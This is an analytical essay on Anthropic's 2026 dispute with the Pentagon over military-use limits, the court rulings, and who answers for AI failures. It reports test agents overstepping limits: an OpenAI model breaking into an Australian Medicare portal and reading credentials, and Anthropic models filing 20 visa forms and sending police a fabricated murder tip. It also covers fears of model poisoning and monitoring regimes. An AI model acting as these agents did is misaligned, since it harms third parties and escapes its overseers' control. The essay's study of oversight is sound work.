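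OpenAI's clause on weapons bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review many such weapons, but it does not prohibit them. OpenAI's clause could therefore allow an autonomous weapon that passed the review, but Anthropic's exclusion would not.

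OpenAI replied to this sort of criticism that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules. If the wording achieves that, it is stronger than a bare promise to obey the law. But it protects Americans only as well as the law did in February 2026, and Amodei complained that this law was already out of date.

The wording added after Altman's announcement rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. This meets much of Amodei's concern. But the word "intentional" leaves a gap, because Anthropic had also warned that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

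The companies also differ in how they could enforce their terms. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its safety stack and use cleared staff. In principle it could notice a breach, while Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's word. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just won the work Anthropic had lost.

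So Anthropic had stricter wording than OpenAI but little means of checking compliance, while OpenAI may have had better means. Which arrangement restrains the military more depends on whether OpenAI would use its controls against a customer it wants to keep. The redacted "System Oversight" section might describe those controls.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after the President's ban. US Central Command used Claude to identify targets, assess intelligence and simulate battles, the Wall Street Journal reported. The six-month transition allowed this. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic's terms did too, since officers, not the model, decided what to bomb.

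The government was therefore relying in wartime on a company it had just accused of endangering American troops. The President had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the transition. In its first emergency motion, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring Claude for itself while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that nobody can replace software overnight mid-campaign, and that this dependence made a supplier with its own conditions so worrying.

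The two exclusions made no visible difference to the bombing. A company can refuse to build autonomous weapons and still help choose targets, so its exclusions do not settle whether it is complicit in a war. Anthropic's critics on this point oppose the war and want the opposite of what Hegseth wanted.

The war also affected the lawsuits. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict.

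### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sends challenges under FASCSA straight to the D.C. Circuit. Its California suit challenged the § 3252 designation, the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Judge Lin suspended all three in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation.

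Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The company had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

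Much of the evidence came from officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in the risk assessment, a four-page memo, that the danger had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity. Lin replied that the exclusions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and that the threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public.

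The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic showed that it had no such control over installed models, which do not change by themselves, and that the military tests each new version before using it. The government then dropped that argument and claimed instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could try that, so the risk did not explain why the government had singled out Anthropic.

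Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin read this as applying to covert attacks, not to a company that openly insists on its contract terms. Hegseth also skipped required steps. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with the company. Anthropic had no chance to correct Michael's technical mistakes before the government acted on them.

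The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth had never withdrawn the order.

Lin also thought that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national defence, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

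She did not give Anthropic a right to set the terms of military use. The Pentagon remained "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and could have ended the relationship over the exclusions alone. A company might find this protection weak, since a secretary can drop it for refusing a clause as long as he does not punish it for explaining why. The protection still matters to the public, which learned what the Pentagon was asking for partly through Amodei's explanations.

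A customer may reasonably trust a supplier less for taking a negotiation to the newspapers. That would be a fair reason to choose another supplier, but it cannot explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

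The wording of the 2018 law is broader. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the law as covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limit the last phrase to hostile manipulation. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm.

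Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests. Katsas considered this manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, so he wrote that manipulation was a "certainty", not just a risk. He had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", but he thought the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. His point has force, because a soldier whose software refuses an urgent request is in the same trouble whatever the programmer's motives.

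According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had given the refusals less weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

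The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could change its government model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
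| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to Katsas and Rao; yes, according to Henderson |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin blocked the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

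Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two laws are worded differently, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The wording explains why the same conduct could fall under one law and not the other. It does not fully explain why Lin found a First Amendment violation and the D.C. Circuit did not, since the Constitution is the same in both cases. Part of the reason may be that Lin was also judging the President's ban and the order to contractors, which were harder to defend as security measures.

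Henderson thought FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as § 3252, so the Pentagon could not use it against a company acting in good faith. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The phrase "any person" supports Katsas's reading, but that reading makes the law extremely broad. All the leading laboratories train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has said publicly that it keeps its own safety controls on military work. If these practices count as manipulation, the Pentagon could probably meet this part of the test for any of the laboratories. The finding would then do little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, and a secretary could choose which of them to exclude.

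Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic remove two exclusions from a contract, whereas the court relied on what the company trains into the model. Katsas connected the two by saying that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. But signing the "any lawful use" term would not have removed this fear. In the California case, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon worried about hidden changes to the model whatever its contractual rights were.

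### The case in November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

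The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision.

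The Pentagon has not softened its position. After the September ruling, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the decision "completely validates the Department's position". The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using the company's products.

### What each side controlled

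When Anthropic refused, the government could replace it. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours, and to seven more companies by May. This supports the view that elected officials decide how the military uses AI and firms only supply it, at least when officials have another supplier. They had no equivalent supplier ready in February, which is why the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

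An executive who says that she acts for the public because officials authorised her work has little justification for keeping a limit those officials want removed. Amodei refused to remove two such limits, but he did so as a private supplier and did not make that claim. However, he had also described military AI as a matter of "existential importance" for democracies, and if he believes that, he should be able to explain why keeping the limits was worth the risk of losing the work. His answer on weapons, that Claude would make fatal mistakes, is more consistent with that view than his answer on surveillance.

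Writers on complicity give less weight to Anthropic's refusal than to what it went on supplying. They hold that the company must still account for its part in the targeting of Iran, whoever authorised it. The government's threats left Anthropic less free to withdraw once the war had begun, but they had not forced it to accept military work originally.

Anthropic kept the power any laboratory has over how its model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Katsas was right to recognize this, and Lin's finding that the company had no way to interfere during a battle does not change it. The Pentagon can test for refusals, but it cannot foresee every request a soldier might make.

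Whether a company exercises public power by limiting what its model will do depends partly on whether users have alternatives. Every manufacturer decides what its product will do, and a truck with a speed limiter does not govern the driver. A model's refusal seems closer to governing because it can block a choice that the law leaves to an officer, but the officer is free to use another tool. The truck comparison is weaker when only one model is approved, because the company's choices then work almost like rules for the people who depend on it. By that test, Anthropic was briefly a quasi-state actor in early 2026, though competition has since weakened its position. Competition would not help much if all the suppliers trained similar limits or mistakes into their models. Excluding Anthropic did not put these choices under public control either, since the Pentagon now depends more on the choices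 of Anthropic's rivals.

### Has Congress claimed the question?

Michael argued that Congress makes the law and companies should not add to it. But Congress has passed no law that settles either exclusion. The two statutes in the court cases concern the security of what the government buys, not whether a machine may choose whom to kill or whether the military may build profiles of Americans from data it has bought. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

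Lawmakers have come closer to deciding whether government agencies may buy personal data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would write limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance into law. Congress could set these limits itself, but one senator's bill does not mean that it has.

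Congress has a role in supply-chain designations because § 3252 requires the secretary to tell the responsible committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth discussed no such measures in the six identical letters he sent, and Lin noted in the order that Congress did not ask for more information. Congress could have asked why the Pentagon needed to exclude a supplier instead of ending its contract.

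So the choice in February was between limits set by a company and limits set mostly by the Pentagon for itself. Hegseth has a better claim than Amodei to decide what the military does, because he answers to an elected president. An act of Congress would have given him a stronger claim. Congress held no recorded vote on the "any lawful use" policy, so voters who wanted a different rule on surveillance could not judge members by how they voted on it.

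## Who answers when something goes wrong

Critics of the ties between AI laboratories and the government predict that after a failure each side will blame the other, and that nobody will be able to question both. Several failures in 2026 partly test this prediction. In the best-documented ones, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) went beyond a company's internal tests and took actions on other people's websites. None of this was military work, which is partly why outsiders know so much about it. By Bovens's definition, the company has answered for such a failure only if it had to explain itself to somebody who could question it, judge it and impose consequences.

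### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI tested a model by asking it to find government spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble getting the figures, so it broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

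The company discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government in September, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then raised the breach at the UN General Assembly. On 6 October a committee of the Australian parliament questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. An Australian parliament has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in the United States.

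Kwon told the committee that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. When asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, he said people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That was probably the most important thing the committee learned, since it means Australians know about the failure only because the company chose to report it. OpenAI has sent similar notices to more than 100 organisations around the world.

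Nobody has penalised OpenAI so far. The government is examining whether the breach broke Australian law and may require companies to report such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support that requirement. The publicity seems to have changed the company's conduct. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

OpenAI's work for the Pentagon did not protect it in Sydney. The Australian government had a reason to be lenient with the company, because it wants American AI companies to invest in the country. But the committee's 12 members included Liberals, who are in opposition, and independents, who have less reason to protect the government's business relationships.

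Kwon told the committee, "We are sorry." No laboratory executive has said as much about defence work. But he was admitting an ordinary wrong and did not claim it had been necessary. If he had argued that OpenAI must run risky tests to keep ahead of China, he would have been closer to claiming dirty hands, and the committee could have asked what the company owed Australians for the risk it had imposed on them.

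### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic published a report admitting that its agents had misused several organisations' websites, including some government agencies' sites. The State Department confirmed that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. All were incomplete, so officials processed none of them, and the department said the model had not hacked its systems, according to Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026). MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, dates the applications to between May and August 2026. An opinion column, PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), dates 19 of them to August 2025, probably by mistake.

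Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before any detective read it. The police publicly criticised Anthropic for telling them late, and a few hours later the company published its report. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism forced the company to publish, but a city police department with no power over AI companies may have done more than anyone else in the episode to hold Anthropic to account.

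The public learned less than the agencies did. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found. It withheld the names of the outside organisations at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. That is reasonable when an agency's website has a security flaw, but nobody can ask the unnamed agencies how they responded. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, considered the disclosure inadequate and urged Anthropic to look harder for the causes, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*.

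The federal government responded through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier. Its leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with the authorities, adding that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, noted that they named no penalty for companies that ignored these instructions. Anthropic restricted its agents' internet access during testing.

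Incomplete visa forms are a nuisance, and a parliamentary inquiry into twenty of them would have been silly, but the dates are more worrying than the harm.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
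| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

Most of the delay in Philadelphia, and probably in Australia, came before the company knew anything, so a law requiring companies to report incidents promptly would not have shortened that part. Shortening it requires monitoring. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

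### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has more power to question the laboratories than either of these forums. Altman could decline an invitation from Sydney, but he would have to persuade a court before ignoring the FTC. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relays reporting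 by Axios.

The FTC's remit is also narrow because its inquiry concerns harm to consumers, and neither the State Department nor the Australian government is a consumer of the product that intruded on it. The incidents would count mainly as evidence about whether the companies took reasonable care and told their customers the truth about safety. As of 1 October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but the law generally reserves these for companies that break an existing rule or order, so a first offender is more likely to get an order governing its conduct.

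The inquiry is still evidence against the strongest version of the dilution claim. If government work shielded a company from the government, OpenAI would probably be protected, yet it received a subpoena. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued it for breaking consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. State officials do not work for the president, so a laboratory's allies in Washington cannot order them to drop a case.

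Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, works closely with the White House. He has suggested that developers should be liable when they assign agents to cybersecurity tests and the agents hack somebody.

### The Accord

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered the executive branch to use for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

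1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

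The Accord fits on one page and has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary. When reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding. The signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law.

A board committee can count as a forum under Bovens's definition. It can summon the chief executive, read the auditor's findings and recommend that the board dismiss her. But directors look after the company, and some chief executives have little to fear from them. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who displeased him. Reports under the Accord also go up within the company, and none of the four layers reports to the public.

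The companies will also pick their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government did not appoint one or settle on a testing method. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but only from firms that a regulator inspects. California has just passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm also warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

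Four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks did not sign: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Anthropic signed, although the Pentagon considers it a supply-chain risk.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. His vice chairs are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, Hindustan Times reported, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

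The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) treats that date as the start of the 120 days the Force has to report to the president, which would make the report due in mid-February 2027. The report is to cover AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a separate study, part of which concerns "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

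On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six companies to set dates for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced afterwards. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the Accord. The government helped to set the date for that review, but the committee is part of the company.

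"If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites. He told the same interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that officials could check what the auditors found, and that product-liability law already covers some of the harm.

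These principles are better than the one the critics feared. Nobody in the government has argued that a laboratory should escape blame because it serves the nation, or that nobody is responsible for an autonomous agent's acts. Clayton's words do not support the idea that a Pentagon contract reduces an executive's responsibility for an agent's behaviour.

The officials who are to judge the AI companies also need their products and want them to succeed, which puts Clayton in an awkward position. He oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which has begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael's department buys from OpenAI, Google and others. Trump said he created the Force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and Kupor described its goal as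 making sure "that we continue to win".

The United States has tried this arrangement before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that one body should not do both, and a 1974 law split the commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. When a body that promotes an industry decides not to punish a company, nobody can tell whether it was being fair or protecting a supplier. Such a body can still judge honestly, and it often knows more about the industry than anyone else does.

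Another problem with the incident-reporting system is that Michael is building it. The system should give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and similar failures at the laboratories. Michael also wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic, and a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Anthropic now has to report its worst mistakes to a system he designs. It may do so scrupulously, but any laboratory on bad terms with the Pentagon has a reason to report as little as it can. US aviation regulators recognised a similar danger in the 1970s and had NASA collect pilots' confidential safety reports, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

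### Dialogue and authority

Democrats in Congress have a more basic complaint. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anybody or merely serve as public relations. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, also notes that it has no statutory authority. It can recommend and warn, but it cannot itself issue subpoenas or fines. When its leaders say that reporting is "not optional", they are relying on powers its members hold in their other jobs, such as Ferguson's power to investigate or Michael's influence over contracts, which neither man was given for this purpose. A company that has no Pentagon contract and deceives no consumers might have little to lose by ignoring the Force.

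Clayton's defence is that the government first has to know what is happening. He wants a dialogue with industry that is "candid and comprehensive", so that officials stay informed without holding companies back. This is a good argument, because laboratories usually see new capabilities first, and companies tell officials more if they don't expect every conversation to end in a lawsuit. Anthropic contacted the Force directly about its incidents when the Force was less than a week old, which suggests that companies see a use for it.

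Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and he has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair. These examples weaken his case. Bank examiners and bankers talk candidly, but both know that Congress has given the examiners the power to demand the bank's records and penalise it. If regulators lack that power, a company can decide for itself how candid to be with them.

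The public also cannot tell what the officials do with what they hear. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House said in August that it would not publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and would share the details only with participating companies. The following month a coalition wrote, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that the public must be able to oversee the government as it reviews these models. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing the details of a test for dangerous capabilities could help somebody cheat on it. But if the government shares the framework only with companies, voters cannot judge whether the officials are doing their job.

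### What the stock market adds

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Its executives now have legal duties of disclosure that they did not have when the company was private. They must publish regular financial reports, describe the main risks to the business and vouch personally for the reports' contents. If they mislead investors about something important, the SEC can investigate and shareholders can sue.

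These duties protect investors by requiring the company to disclose whatever might affect the value of its shares. In a company of that size, twenty bogus visa forms are unlikely to need disclosing. The SEC designed its 2023 rule on cyber incidents for break-ins at the company itself, not for cases where the company's software breaks in somewhere else. The company would have to disclose its dispute with the Pentagon, which Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars. The public will therefore probably learn more from the listing about the company's disputes with the government than about its models' misbehaviour.

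It also creates an imbalance, because investors could sue Amodei for misdescribing the company's military terms to them but have no such remedy if Michael does so. The day after the listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, Freedom Bunker reported. Published accounts of those terms list weapons development among the permitted uses.

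Shareholders may also want the wrong things. They could punish an executive for hiding a failure, but they could just as easily punish her for turning down profitable military work. And although Google has been publicly listed since 2004, the fullest account of what it promised the Pentagon came from The Intercept's lawsuit.

National security can override even a company's ordinary duties. Securities law lets companies depart from the usual bookkeeping rules when they cooperate with the government on national-security matters under a written directive. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated his power to authorise such directives to the director of national intelligence, a post Clayton now holds.

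### Where most forums cannot see

The American bombing of Iran, in which officers used Claude to help identify targets, raises the same question of who answers, but much less about it is public. Congressional committees with security clearances and the Pentagon's inspector general could ask about it, but only if somebody tells them there is something to ask about. Both count as forums, since Bovens does not require a forum to be public.

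In the visa and Philadelphia cases, Anthropic found the problem by reading its own records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts". It could not have done this for Iran, because it had no access to what officers typed into Claude on the classified networks. If the model confused two men with the same name and a commander acted on the result, only the military would have the record, if it had kept one.

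OpenAI may be better placed, since it keeps control of its safety systems and has staff with security clearances working with the military. An engineer who noticed such an error could report it to the company and the Pentagon, but she would risk prison if she called a newspaper. The Pentagon would have to decide whether to tell Congress about its own mistake.

Australian officials knew which company to blame as soon as they read its email, and their prime minister could complain publicly. But a family in Iran whose house a missile destroyed has no way of finding out whether a language model was involved, and nobody will tell them.

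Even the new safeguards mostly do not cover mistakes in military use. Michael's system is for warnings from laboratories to the government, and neither he nor the rest of the Force has announced one for mistakes that soldiers notice while using the models. If soldiers' reports went to the same place, the Pentagon would receive complaints about its own mistakes in using products it had chosen. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could give an outside view, but they would need security clearances to examine military use, and the milestones that CNA lists do not mention clearances.
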